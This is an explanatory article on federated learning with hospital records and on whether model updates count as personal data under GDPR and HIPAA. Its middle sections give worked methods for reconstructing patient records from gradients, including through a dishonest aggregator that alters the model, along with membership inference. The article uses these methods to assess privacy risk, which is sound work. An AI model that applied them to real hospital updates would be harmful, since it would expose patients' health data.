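# Federated Learning on Health Records and Privacy Law: What Sharing Only Model Parameters Does and Does Not Settle

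## How does federated learning on hospital records work, and which legal terms matter?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on records that several organisations hold, without any of them handing the records over. Each organisation (a *site*, which in health care usually means a hospital) trains the model on its own computers and sends out only the model's *parameters*, or *weights*, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A server called the *aggregator* combines what the sites send. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name, for a method intended for mobile phones. Hospitals took the method up because they also had valuable records that were hard to put in one place.

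In federated learning, each hospital keeps its records and shares numbers computed from them. How privacy law treats those numbers, and the model they produce, depends on what the hospitals compute and who receives the results.

### Why hospitals do not simply pool their records

A model trained at one hospital picks up the peculiarities of that hospital's patients and scanners. Rieke, Hancox and colleagues (2020), in *The Future of Digital Health with Federated Learning*, describe how an unbalanced mix of ages, or images from only one manufacturer's machines, can worsen predictions for groups and sites missing from the training data. For rare diseases, one hospital may not have enough cases to train a model at all. Federated training across hospitals can help a good deal. Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues (2025), in *Technical insights and legal considerations for advancing federated learning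 in bioinformatics*, cite a federated model for classifying breast density that was 6% more accurate than single-site models and generalised 46% better.

Rieke and colleagues give several reasons why it is hard to copy all the records into one database, the obvious alternative to federated learning. Researchers need appropriate patient consent and ethical approval before they can use health data. Deleting names and birth dates often fails to hide patients' identities, because a few remaining items in a record may be enough to identify someone, and a three-dimensional CT or MRI scan can contain enough detail to reconstruct a face. Anonymising the data thoroughly enough to prevent this would probably make it useless. Once a hospital has released a copy, it has no practical way to get it back if a patient's permission changes.

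Law is only one of the reasons hospitals don't pool their records. Hospitals spend a lot of time and money building good datasets and are reluctant to give them away. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) lists cost, privacy and regulation among the reasons much of biomedicine lacks large central datasets. For projects that cross borders, *Federated networks and secondary uses of health data* (Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani, 2025) points to strict and fragmented legal frameworks. In the United States, *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (Bottomly, Barnes and colleagues) warns that changes in government funding may break up existing shared biomedical repositories.

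### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds, and a typical round runs like this:

1. The aggregator sends every site the same starting model.
2. Each site trains that model on its own records for a while, which changes the weights.
3. Each site sends back an *update*: its new weights, the change in them, or the gradients explained below.
4. The aggregator averages the updates into a new shared model.
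5. The aggregator sends the new model to the sites, and they start again from step 2.

The sites repeat this for a fixed number of rounds, or until the shared model performs well enough. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025), a paper by the EU and Spanish data protection regulators, describes the same stopping rule and much the same steps. The *finished model* is the model that exists when the rounds stop.

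Averaging the parameters of two models does not always produce a working model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of models to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. When the two models started from different random parameters, their average performed badly, but when they started from the same ones, the average made much smaller errors on the full set of images than either model alone. This is why the aggregator sends every participant the same model at the start of each round.

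The averaging itself is simple. For any one weight in the model,

new weight = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + … + (n_K/n) × w_K

where K is the number of sites, w₁ is the weight that site 1 sends back, n₁ is the number of records at site 1, and n is the number of records at all the sites together. In words: multiply each site's weight by that site's share of all the records, then add up the results.

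Suppose hospital A has 3,000 records and sends back a value of 0.40 for one of the model's weights, while hospital B has 1,000 records and sends back 0.80. The aggregator multiplies each value by that hospital's share of the records and adds the results, so the new weight is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.50. A plain average would have given 0.60. The aggregator repeats this calculation for every weight in the model. One of the small image models in McMahan and colleagues' experiments had 1,663,370 weights.

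The formula weights each hospital by its number of records because the aim is to minimize the model's average error over all 4,000 patients, whichever hospital holds their records. That average is three quarters of hospital A's average error plus one quarter of hospital B's, so the formula uses the same shares.

### Weights and gradients

Descriptions of federated learning often say that sites share "weights or gradients", as if the choice hardly mattered. In the simplest case it doesn't matter, as the arithmetic shows.

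A *gradient* is the list of numbers saying how the model's error changes as each weight changes. To train, a computer works out the gradient and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose the two hospitals both began the round with a weight of 0.60 and a learning rate of 0.1. Hospital A finds a gradient of 2 and moves to 0.40. Hospital B finds a gradient of −2 and moves to 0.80. The aggregator averages the two weights and gets 0.50, as before.

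The hospitals can instead send their gradients. The aggregator averages them, 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = 1, and takes the step itself, 0.60 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.50. The result is the same, and McMahan and colleagues show that this always holds if each site takes a single step using all its records. Under that condition, federated training also gives the same result as training on the pooled records.

So it is not reassuring that a hospital sends "only weights", because an aggregator that knows the starting weight and the learning rate can calculate the gradient. For example, if the starting weight is 0.60, the learning rate is 0.1, and the hospital sends back 0.40, the gradient was 2.

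Sites usually take many training steps before sending back their weights, because this reduces communication. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, it cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. The returned weights then combine the effects of many gradients, so the aggregator can no longer recover any single gradient by simple subtraction. The result also no longer exactly matches pooled training, because each site's model drifts towards its own patients between averages. Whether someone could still reconstruct a patient's record from such an update is an empirical question, and researchers have had some success in trying.

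### Who takes part, and who sees what

Federated learning on phones and federated learning between hospitals use the same algorithm but differ in most other ways. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) puts the typical number of participating organisations at 2 to 100, compared with as many as ten billion devices. A phone will probably contribute only once to a given training task, and the server does not identify it individually, whereas a hospital is identified and almost always online. Malpetti and colleagues add that in projects between institutions, every data holder has to take part in every update.

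In a hospital project, the aggregator receives a long series of updates from a known institution, all computed from the same patients' records. In a federation of five hospitals, each update is one of only five in its round, while a phone's update may be one of thousands. Privacy claims made about phones therefore need to be rechecked before they are applied to hospitals.

A *peer-to-peer* design has no aggregator. Each site sends its update directly to some or all of the others and does its own averaging. Avent and colleagues do not count this as federated learning, since their definition requires a central server; the European Union paper does. Who sees a single site's update matters more than the label. Rieke and colleagues note that when there is an aggregator, the other hospitals receive only parameters averaged over several participants and need not know who those participants are.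 Without an aggregator, other hospitals receive a hospital's individual update. Avent and colleagues point out that somebody still has to choose the model and its settings when there is no server. That role will affect who is legally responsible.

In one mixed design, regional groups of hospitals each have their own aggregator and exchange models with other regions. Malpetti and colleagues describe another, in which one server receives contributions masked with random noise and a second receives only the noise, so that the noise can be removed from the total at the end. This protects the individual hospital as long as the two servers do not collude. Malpetti and colleagues knew of no bioinformatics application that ran without a server.

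Designs also differ in how the data are divided. In *horizontal* federated learning the sites hold the same kinds of facts about different patients. Shi, Li and Cai (2026), in *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, give the example of several hospitals that each have MRI scans of their own patients. In *vertical* federated learning the sites hold different facts about the same patients, as when a hospital has the scans and a biobank has the genetic data. (There is also *federated transfer learning*, for sites that share neither patients nor kinds of data.)

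The averaging formula above applies to the horizontal design, which is by far the most common in bioinformatics, according to Malpetti and colleagues. In vertical training, the participants have to establish which patients they have in common. They then exchange intermediate results of the calculation rather than model parameters, according to Avent and colleagues. A legal conclusion about averaged weights does not automatically cover those intermediate results.

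Much of the research published as federated learning in health care never involved separate hospitals. *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare* (Santos and Keane, 2026) cites a 2024 systematic review by Teo and colleagues, which found that only 5.2% of studies involved real clinical application. Most of the rest were proofs of concept, or simulations in which researchers took data already gathered in one place, split them into parts, and trained on each part as if it came from a separate hospital.

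Shi and colleagues report an often-cited result in which a federated brain-tumour model reached 99% of the performance of one trained on pooled data. The scans came from a public research collection, so someone had already pooled them. The experiment is good evidence about accuracy, but it does not show that hospitals can reach 99% when they must first negotiate agreements and get updates through each other's firewalls. Santos and Keane note that real projects usually still need formal agreements even though no raw data move.

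### The legal vocabulary

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR) is the European Union's law on *personal data*, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. Health data are personal data, including data about care, that reveal something about a person's physical or mental health. The GDPR treats them as a special category and generally bans their use. An organisation that wants to use them needs both a *legal basis*, such as consent or a task in the public interest, and one of the listed exceptions to the ban. The GDPR does not cover *anonymous data*, which do not relate to an identifiable person, so whether it applies to a model update depends on whether the update counts as anonymous. The United Kingdom has kept its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU.

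Duties under the GDPR depend on an organisation's role. A *controller* decides why and how to process personal data. Organisations that decide this together are *joint controllers*. A *processor* handles the data on a controller's behalf and under its instructions. A hospital that joins a project to predict sepsis from its own records will normally be a controller, while a cloud company that only runs the server for the hospitals will often be a processor. Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani stress that the parties cannot change these roles by contract, because the roles depend on the law and on what each organisation actually does.

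In the United States, the main federal law is the *Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act* (HIPAA). Its privacy rules bind *covered entities*: health plans, health care providers that send claims and similar transactions electronically, and clearinghouses, which convert billing data from one format to another. Many contractors that handle patient information for them also have duties. *Protected health information* (PHI) is individually identifiable health information held by any of these organisations. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (Gorkhali and Shrestha, 2026) summarises the security rules as requiring organisations to protect electronic PHI with administrative, physical and technical safeguards. The EU's GDPR can apply to almost any organisation that processes personal data, whereas under HIPAA the same facts about a patient may be PHI in a hospital's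 database but not in an unrelated app company's.

### Three places where personal data may occur

The European Union paper identifies three points in a federated project at which personal data may be present: local training, the updates that participants exchange, and the finished model. Each raises a separate legal question, although people tend to treat them as one when they say that "no patient data leave the hospital".

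Training a model locally on hospital records counts as processing personal data, even if nobody outside the hospital ever sees a record. Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani go further and argue that an outside researcher who sends a model to be trained at the hospital also needs a legal basis, because the researcher determines what the data are used for.

The updates are harder to classify. They contain numbers derived from records, not the records themselves, and the regulators' paper leaves the controller to assess case by case whether anyone can extract information about a patient from those numbers.

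The finished model needs a separate assessment. Many rounds of averaging may make any one patient harder to detect in it, but it can still retain traces of its training data. It also remains after the project ends and may be shared with people who took no part in the training.

The answers can easily differ for the local training, the updates and the finished model. Even if the updates are anonymous, each hospital still needs a legal basis for the training it does on its own premises. Forty hospitals might also produce a finished model from which nobody can learn anything about any patient, but the aggregator may have spent months receiving updates from one small clinic, and those updates may still not be anonymous.

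## What can be learned about a patient from a model update?

Someone who receives a hospital's update can sometimes recover a patient's whole record from it. In the simplest case, this takes one division for each item in the record.

### One patient and one unit

Suppose a hospital is training a model to predict whether patients will be readmitted, using their age, the length of their stay in days, and their sex (recorded as 0 or 1). The model is a single *linear unit*. It multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds the results and one more adjustable number called the *bias*, and converts the total into a probability.

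The first patient is 68, stayed 3 days and has sex 1. The model predicts a 20% chance of readmission, and the patient is not readmitted, so the prediction was 0.2 too high. This difference is the *error term*. With the standard way of scoring yes-or-no predictions, the gradients are

weight gradient = error term × input

bias gradient = error term

The three weights therefore have gradients 0.2 × (68, 3, 1) = (13.6, 0.6, 0.2), and the bias has gradient 0.2. Anyone who receives these four numbers can divide the first three by the fourth to recover the patient's values, (68, 3, 1).

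The sign of the bias gradient also reveals the outcome. A predicted probability lies between 0 and 1, so the error term is positive for a patient who was not readmitted and negative for one who was.

If the hospital sends its new weights after one training step, the aggregator can divide the change in each weight by the change in the bias. The learning rate cancels, so the aggregator doesn't need to know it.

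Suppose the hospital adds a second patient, who is 54, stayed 10 days and is coded 0 for sex. The model predicts a 50% chance of readmission and the patient is readmitted, so the error term is −0.5. This patient's gradients are (−27, −5, 0) for the weights and −0.5 for the bias. If the hospital calculates one gradient from both patients, their contributions add up to (−13.4, −4.4, 0.2) for the weights and −0.3 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient, as before, now gives (44.7, 14.7, −0.7), which matches neither patient's record. Averaging the contributions instead of adding them would halve all four gradients but give the same result after division.

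A *batch* is the group of records used to calculate one gradient. With a single unit, the division fails once the batch contains two records.

### Separating patients in a larger model

A neural network may have a thousand units in its first layer, each applying its own weights to the same record. In a common design called *ReLU*, a unit passes on its weighted total if that total is positive, and zero otherwise. A patient for whom a unit passes on zero adds nothing to that unit's gradient, so the gradient mixes only the records of patients who activated the unit. If just one patient in the batch did so, dividing the gradient for the unit's weights by the gradient for its bias returns that patient's record exactly.

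Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, showed how one recovered record can help recover others. Suppose the mixed numbers above belong to one unit of a larger network, and only the 68-year-old activated a second unit. The aggregator divides the second unit's gradients and gets the 68-year-old's record. Because it has a copy of the model, it can run this record through it and calculate what the patient contributed to the first unit's gradients, (13.6, 0.6, 0.2) and 0.2. Subtracting that from the mixture leaves (−27, −5, 0) and −0.5, and dividing gives the second patient's record, (54, 10, 0). In a large batch, each record removed this way may leave another patient alone in some unit.

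The aggregator needs the patient's outcome to do the subtraction, but it can try each possible outcome and keep the one that reproduces the bias gradient it received. The same check distinguishes a real record from a mixture, because no outcome reproduces that gradient for a mixture.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested this on a small network with 1,000 ReLU units. They assumed that the aggregator followed the rules and only looked at what it received. On photographs from ImageNet, a public image collection, the method exactly recovered 99.7% from batches of 64, 94.7% from batches of 128, and 17.5% from batches of 256. On a table of smartphone motion measurements, it recovered 100% from batches of 64 and 47.5% from batches of 128. On handwritten digits, it recovered 48% and 2% at those same batch sizes.

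These results depend on three conditions: every unit in the first layer receives the whole record, the site takes a single training step, and the network's weights are random and untrained. Networks that meet the first condition are common for tables of patient data. Sites receive an untrained network in the first round of a project that starts from scratch, but not in later rounds.

### Searching for a record that fits

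Networks for images usually begin with small filters that slide across the picture, so no unit receives the whole image and the division doesn't directly apply. An attacker can search instead:

1. Make up a record, for example an image of random pixels.
2. Run it through the model that the site started from, and calculate the gradient it would have produced.
3. Measure how far this gradient is from the one the site sent.
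4. Change the made-up record slightly so that the distance shrinks, and repeat from step 2.

A single attack may take around ten thousand repetitions. The attacker needs the site's update, the starting model, the size of the images and the number of images. An aggregator ordinarily has the first two, and *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey with its own experiments, counts all four as information an aggregator can readily get. The term *gradient inversion* covers both this search and the division method.

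Zhu, Liu and Han introduced the search in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), when many people thought gradients were safe to share. They recovered images pixel by pixel and text word by word. Their public code used a small, simple network. In *Inverting Gradients* (2020), Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues reconstructed high-resolution images from the gradients of deep networks, including trained ones. They reported that averaging gradients over several images or training steps did not protect users.

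Hatamizadeh and colleagues studied the reconstruction of medical images from model updates in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022). *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) reports that these reconstructions relied heavily on prior knowledge of how such images are structured. That knowledge would be less useful for reconstructing holiday photographs, but anyone attacking a hospital could easily get it from public collections of scans. Relying on prior knowledge also makes the results harder to interpret. The ribs in a convincing reconstruction of a chest may come from the attacker's general knowledge of chests, and only the parts that differ between patients count as a leak.

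Newer attacks add an image generator trained on public data. According to *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), this helps because the attacker searches over the generator's relatively few settings instead of every pixel, which excludes most of the meaningless images that might also fit the gradient. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists other extensions, including attacks on large batches and attacks that combine leaks from several rounds. Combining rounds matters for hospitals because they train on the same patients each time.

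### Membership inference and model inversion

Two other techniques start from different information and yield less than a full record.

In *membership inference*, the attacker already has a person's record and tries to find out whether it was used in training. This can harm the person even though the attack doesn't directly reveal new entries in the record. For example, if a model was trained only on patients with HIV, learning that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

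The two-patient example shows how an attacker can use an update to test whether a particular patient was in the batch. Suppose the attacker knows that the batch held two patients and has the record of a 40-year-old who stayed 7 days, has sex coded as 1 and was not readmitted. The starting model gives this person a 30% risk of readmission, so their contribution to the gradients would have been (12, 2.1, 0.3) and 0.3. Subtracting this contribution from the combined gradients and dividing the first three remaining numbers by the fourth gives a second patient aged 42.3 with a sex of 0.17. No such patient can exist, so the 40-year-old was not in the batch. If the attacker tries the 68-year-old's record instead, the same calculation gives a plausible second patient.

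With realistic batches, an attacker can estimate the probability that a person's record was used in training. Models tend to make smaller errors on records they were trained on, so the attacker compares the model's error on the person's record with its error on similar records known not to have been used. This works on a finished model as well as on an update. It also requires much less leaked information than reconstructing a record, because the attacker only has to decide whether the record was used. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi cite research showing that secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the aggregator, is not enough to prevent this attack.

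In *model inversion*, the attacker starts from the finished model and looks for inputs that it associates strongly with a particular output. The attacker can also fill in a missing fact about someone by finding the value that best fits the model and the facts already known. In a well-known example from 2014, Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues studied models that choose a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin. They showed that someone with the model and some demographic information about a patient could predict the patient's genetic markers.

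Some of what model inversion reveals about a patient is ordinary inference. If a genetic variant lowers the dose people need, a good model lets anyone who knows a patient's dose guess the variant, even if that patient was not in the training data. Gradient inversion, in contrast, recovers the records of patients whose data the hospital used in training.

### What makes reconstruction easier or harder

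Larger batches make all gradient inversion harder, but the batch size at which an attack fails varies widely. Valadi and colleagues tested the search method on five modern image models at ordinary resolution. With a batch of one, they recovered a partly recognisable image from only one model, Swin-T, and with a batch of two, that reconstruction was noise. The division method still worked on batches of 128 when used on a network that suited it.

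Du and colleagues give a general reason why the size of a batch matters. If a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, at least one other batch produces exactly the same gradient, and searching cannot tell the two apart. For example, 64 colour images of 128 by 128 pixels contain about 3.1 million numbers, nearly twice the number of weights in the 1.66-million-weight image model that McMahan and colleagues used. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the search worked well only for batches of fewer than about 30 images and resolutions below 64 by 64 pixels. This limit gives little protection to tables, because a hundred patients with thirty entries each make only 3,000 numbers, and even a small network has more parameters than that.

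The search method works much less well as the number of local training steps increases. Du and colleagues attacked batches of four and eight small images and scored the results on a scale where 0 means identical and anything above 0.1 is, in their judgement, unrecognisable. For the four-image batch, the score was 0.02 after one local step, 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight. By four steps, every combination of attack and dataset scored above 0.1, which puts a fairly tight limit on the earlier claim by Geiping and colleagues that averaging over steps does not protect the data. A hospital with 3,000 records and batches of 32 takes 94 steps to go through its data once.

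Extra training steps don't always protect the patient, though. If the hospital in the first example trained repeatedly on the 68-year-old's record alone, every step would change the weights in proportion to that record, so the ratio of the total changes would still be (68, 3, 1). Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave extending their method to multi-step updates for future work.

The risk of reconstruction also depends on the stage of training. Du and colleagues attacked nine image models throughout 100 rounds of training and found that reconstruction worked mainly in the early rounds. For one model, it stopped working after about 15 rounds. A project that starts from a trained model may therefore be safer in this respect than one that starts from random weights.

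Small details of a network's architecture can determine whether images can be reconstructed from an update. Most image networks contain *normalisation* steps, which rescale the numbers passing between layers. Valadi and colleagues compared two versions of a network called ResNet18 with the same depth, width and capacity. Normalisation came before each filtering step in the first version and after it in the second. They could reconstruct recognisable images only from the first. When they froze the normalisation in the second version, so that it no longer depended on the images in the batch, they could reconstruct images from that one too. Someone reading a description of a hospital project would be unlikely to notice such a difference or think to ask about it.

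### An aggregator that alters the model

This section has so far assumed that the aggregator is honest. A dishonest aggregator can send out a model with weights chosen to make patients easier to tell apart.

*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an aggregator can recover individual patients' records by giving every unit in the first layer the same weights but a different bias. Every unit then calculates the same score for a patient but becomes active at a different threshold. Suppose one unit is active for patients who score above 50 and another for those who score above 51. After some rescaling, subtracting one unit's gradient from the other's leaves only the contribution of patients who score between 50 and 51. If there is one such patient, dividing the remaining weight gradient by the remaining bias gradient gives that patient's record. If there are several,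 the aggregator splits that range into narrower ones in the next round.

In a test with one simulated site, the aggregator recovered all 2,048 of the site's records in 11 rounds. The records were income data from a US census survey, and the site used them as a single batch. The aggregator changed only the values of the network's existing parameters and added nothing to it.

The new attack also lets the attacker identify which reconstructed records are correct, using a mathematical test that shows when a band holds only one record. Without such a test, a false row in a table may look just like a real one, whereas a badly reconstructed photograph is obviously nonsense. In the two-patient example, an age of 44.7 and a stay of 14.7 days would seem plausible, and only the impossible value for sex reveals the mixture. An earlier attack, used for comparison, had nearly 1,000 of the records correct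 after four rounds, but it had also produced about 430 false ones, and the attacker had no way to tell them apart.

Clinical text can leak in the same way. Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, divided public, de-identified discharge summaries and radiology reports among six simulated sites training a small language model. The aggregator inserted an extra layer where words enter the model, again with a series of thresholds, and reconstructed between 31% and 44% of sentences exactly. Larger batches barely reduced this rate. For discharge summaries, using one method of splitting text into words and word pieces, it fell from 42% at a batch size of 64 to 37% at 256. The aggregator recovered more clinical terms when the text was split with a method designed for radiology, which keeps more medical terms whole.

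No site in that experiment used any protection, and Parampottupadam and colleagues describe their figures as an upper limit. The extra layer made the model 1.4% larger, so a hospital would notice it if it compared the model's size with what it expected.

### How realistic are these attacks?

Du and colleagues conclude that gradient inversion is "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible", while Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi conclude that researchers have underestimated the leakage. Both groups have good evidence, but they tested different things. Du and colleagues ran the search method on image networks, many of them deep, and included sites that take several local steps. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi used division on a shallow network after a single step.

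Part of the disagreement also comes from when the papers were written. Du and colleagues wrote that an aggregator that doesn't alter the model could use division to reconstruct only a single image, and only from a shallow network. The 2026 work still uses a shallow network, but it reconstructs most of a batch of 128 images.

Researchers also disagree about whether to worry about a cheating aggregator. Du and colleagues consider it excessive to assume one, because hospitals could easily spot the altered model. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical check on the model's parameters that each site runs before training, and argues that with such checks these attacks pose no serious threat to practical systems. This seems right, provided that sites run the check. But Parampottupadam and colleagues say that current federated learning software does not require one, and Diana and colleagues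 assume that sites train whatever model they receive. In a particular project, one can find out by asking the hospitals whether and how they inspect the incoming model.

The best evidence that honest aggregators learn little comes from Valadi and colleagues. They strengthened the search method and gave the attacker a batch of one image with the correct labels, but the attack still mostly failed on modern image models. Five of the seven researchers work for Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software. They wrote partly in response to a Swedish pilot on heart-failure readmissions that did not continue after the data protection regulator raised the risk that model updates could reveal patient data. They acknowledge that they tested only one image per setting and excluded attackers with trained image generators. They also say that common medical-imaging set-ups, with small networks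 and low-resolution images, resemble the ones they found vulnerable, so their conclusions should not be extended to those set-ups.

Taken together, the experiments suggest that reconstructing patient data from an update is unlikely when hospitals train a large, modern image model for many steps per round and the aggregator is honest. Reconstruction looks quite feasible when they train a wide, simple network on tabular data in small batches, with one step per round. Many medical projects fall somewhere between these cases, and the published experiments don't settle whether reconstruction is feasible for them.

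### The most exposed patient

The European Union paper on federated learning notes that reconstructing training data is complicated and works for only a fraction of the data. In a hospital with 3,000 patients, even 1% would be 30 people, and the harm would depend on which patients they were.

The division method first recovers the records of unusual patients, those at the edges of the data. It relies on a patient being the only one in the batch to activate a unit, which is possible only if some threshold separates that patient from everyone else. In a table of hospital stays, this might be the one 98-year-old or the one patient who stayed for four months. A patient of average age with an average stay is surrounded by similar patients, and that record stays hidden until the outer ones have been removed.

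Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi traced this in a batch of 256 records. The method recovered 17 records in its first pass, then 18, 13, 10 and 3, before stopping at a total of 61 (24%). The vast majority of these were atypical, meaning they activated units that few other records activated. The test did not use patient data, but the geometry is the same for patients. *Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses a different method and also reports that privacy protection is unevenly distributed.

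Being unusual can also protect a patient. An image generator trained on public pictures is bad at producing things that were rare in its training data, and Du and colleagues found that attacks using one did much worse on images unlike that data. They also found that the search method often recovered an object's outline but not its detail, such as a clock without the time on it. For a scan, that could mean recovering an ordinary-looking chest without the rare tumour.

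Which patient is most at risk depends on the attack, and an average success rate does not show this for either attack. A hospital that tests its own updates on randomly chosen records would probably pick mostly typical patients, who are the last to be exposed by division. It would learn more by first testing the records with the oldest patient, the longest stay and the rarest diagnosis.

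## When is a model update personal data under European law?

The GDPR has no special rule for model parameters, so an update is personal data only if it meets the general definition in Article 4(1). Under that definition, the information must relate to a person, and that person must be identified or identifiable.

Information *relates* to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. A discharge letter relates to the patient because of its content. A log of hospital bed cleaning times may relate to a cleaner because of its effect, if a manager can use it to see who works slowly.

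The person must also be *identifiable*. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, says in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that it is enough to be able to tell the person apart from others, even without a name, in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. Recital 26, an explanatory passage in the GDPR, adds that one must consider all the *means reasonably likely to be used* to identify the person, by the controller or by anyone else. Which means are reasonably likely depends on objective factors such as cost, time and the available technology.

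### What the Court of Justice has decided

In three judgments, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, explained whose means of identifying a person count. None involved a machine-learning model, but the judgments bind national courts and regulators, so they carry more weight than anything the regulators have written.

In *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the Court considered German government websites that stored their visitors' internet addresses. Only a visitor's internet provider could connect an address to a name. The Court held that the addresses could still be personal data for the government, because one organisation need not hold all the information that identifies someone. After a cyber attack, for example, the government could go to the competent authority, which could get the name from the provider. The Court added that a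 route to identification does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is in reality insignificant.

In *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel v Scania* (2023), the CJEU considered vehicle identification numbers, which describe lorries but appear next to the owner's name on the registration certificate. The Court held that the number is personal data for any business that can reasonably link it to a person. When a business can do so, the number is also personal data "indirectly" for the manufacturer that supplies it, even if the manufacturer cannot make the link itself.

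The closest parallel to a hospital sending out updates is *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025) (*SRB*). The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It labelled each comment with a random code and sent 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the Board could match the codes to the authors. Some authors complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

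The Court held that the comments remained personal data for the sender, which could still match them to their authors. For Deloitte, they might not be personal data, but only if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the authors in another way, such as by comparing the comments with other information. The Court did not decide whether Deloitte could do either. It added that if the comments went to a third party that might be able to identify the authors, they would be personal data for that transfer and for whatever the third party did with them.

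The Court also held that the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends only on the point of view of the organisation collecting it. The Single Resolution Board therefore had to mention Deloitte, even if Deloitte could not identify anyone. By the same reasoning, a hospital whose updates are personal data from its own point of view should tell patients about the aggregator, however little the aggregator can learn.

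The same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, so whether a model update is personal data depends on the organisation. Lawyers, including Chiara (2025) in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, call this a *relative* approach.

### The regulators' test for trained models

*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB's guidance for national regulators, covers trained models, including those that someone intends to train further. A hospital that sends back its new weights is sending a model trained only on its own patients in that round, so the opinion seems to apply directly. If the hospital sends a gradient instead, an aggregator that has the starting weights and the learning rate can turn it into a working model.

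The Board's reasoning is that parameters can "absorb" personal data. They may look nothing like the original records and still hold information that someone can get out. The Board therefore considers a model anonymous only if both of these risks are insignificant for every person in the training data:

- that someone extracts personal data about them directly from the model, including by statistical inference;
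- that someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident.

Dividing a weight gradient by a bias gradient to get a patient's record is an example of extraction. An example of a query is running a known patient's record through the model to see whether the error is small enough to suggest that the model was trained on that record.

The hospital has to produce the evidence that the model is anonymous. The Board suggests that regulators look for the results of attack tests and the ratio of training data to parameters, among other things. The ratio matters because a small batch is easier to reconstruct from a large model. Passing a test only shows that the model resists the attack tested. If the regulator cannot confirm from the hospital's documents that the model is anonymous, it may conclude that the hospital has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

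### The 2026 draft guidelines

The Board adopted its draft guidelines on anonymisation on 7 July 2026, which are more detailed than the opinion and apply to all kinds of data. The law firm Sidley notes in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) that the final version is meant to replace an opinion from 2014. The consultation closed on 30 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on draft guidelines on anonymisation*, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The draft shows how the regulators now think, but they may still change it.

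An organisation can apply the draft in two ways. Under the *contextual approach*, it asks whether each likely recipient could realistically re-identify someone, given its access to the data, outside information and resources. Under the *simplified approach*, it ignores differences between recipients and asks whether re-identification is possible for anyone. If a hospital's update passes the simplified approach, the hospital can be confident that the update is anonymous. An update that fails may still be anonymous for a particular recipient, so the hospital can then use the contextual approach.

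Both approaches use the same criteria:

- *No Record Isolation*: the data contain no combination of values that is unique to one person.
- *No Linkage*: nobody can match a record in the data with information about the same person held elsewhere.
- *No Inference*: nobody can use the data to draw a conclusion that is both *specific*, meaning about one identifiable person, and *meaningful*, meaning that it could affect that person's rights or interests and does not come from general knowledge about the population.

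Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. If the data fail one, the organisation has to investigate further, because a unique record does not always identify a person.

An update usually has no rows to isolate or link, since each number in it combines the contributions of many patients. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from the No Inference criterion, which the Board says covers recovering individual records from totals. In one of the Board's examples, a company publishes the total pay of its six engineers, €550,000, and an internal report gives the total for five of them, €480,000. Anyone with both figures can subtract to find that the sixth engineer earns €70,000. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack on gradients applies the same subtraction to patients' contributions.

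The Board also suggests a way to check whether a conclusion depends on one person's record. The check applies the same process A, here the hospital's local training, to the original dataset D and to a copy D′ without any data about John Smith, then compares the results, A(D) and A(D′). If someone can draw the same conclusion about John Smith from both results, the conclusion comes from the population at large. If they can draw it only from A(D), the data relate to him.

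Suppose an update shows that patients over 65 who go home within three days are often readmitted. Someone who receives it might guess that a 68-year-old neighbour who stayed three days is at risk of readmission. They could make the same guess even if the hospital had left the neighbour out of the training data, so the guess does not make the update personal data.

In the readmission network where only the 68-year-old patient activated one unit, dividing that unit's gradients returns the patient's record, (68, 3, 1). If the hospital removes the patient from the batch, all of that unit's gradients become zero and the division no longer returns a record. The original update therefore relates to the patient.

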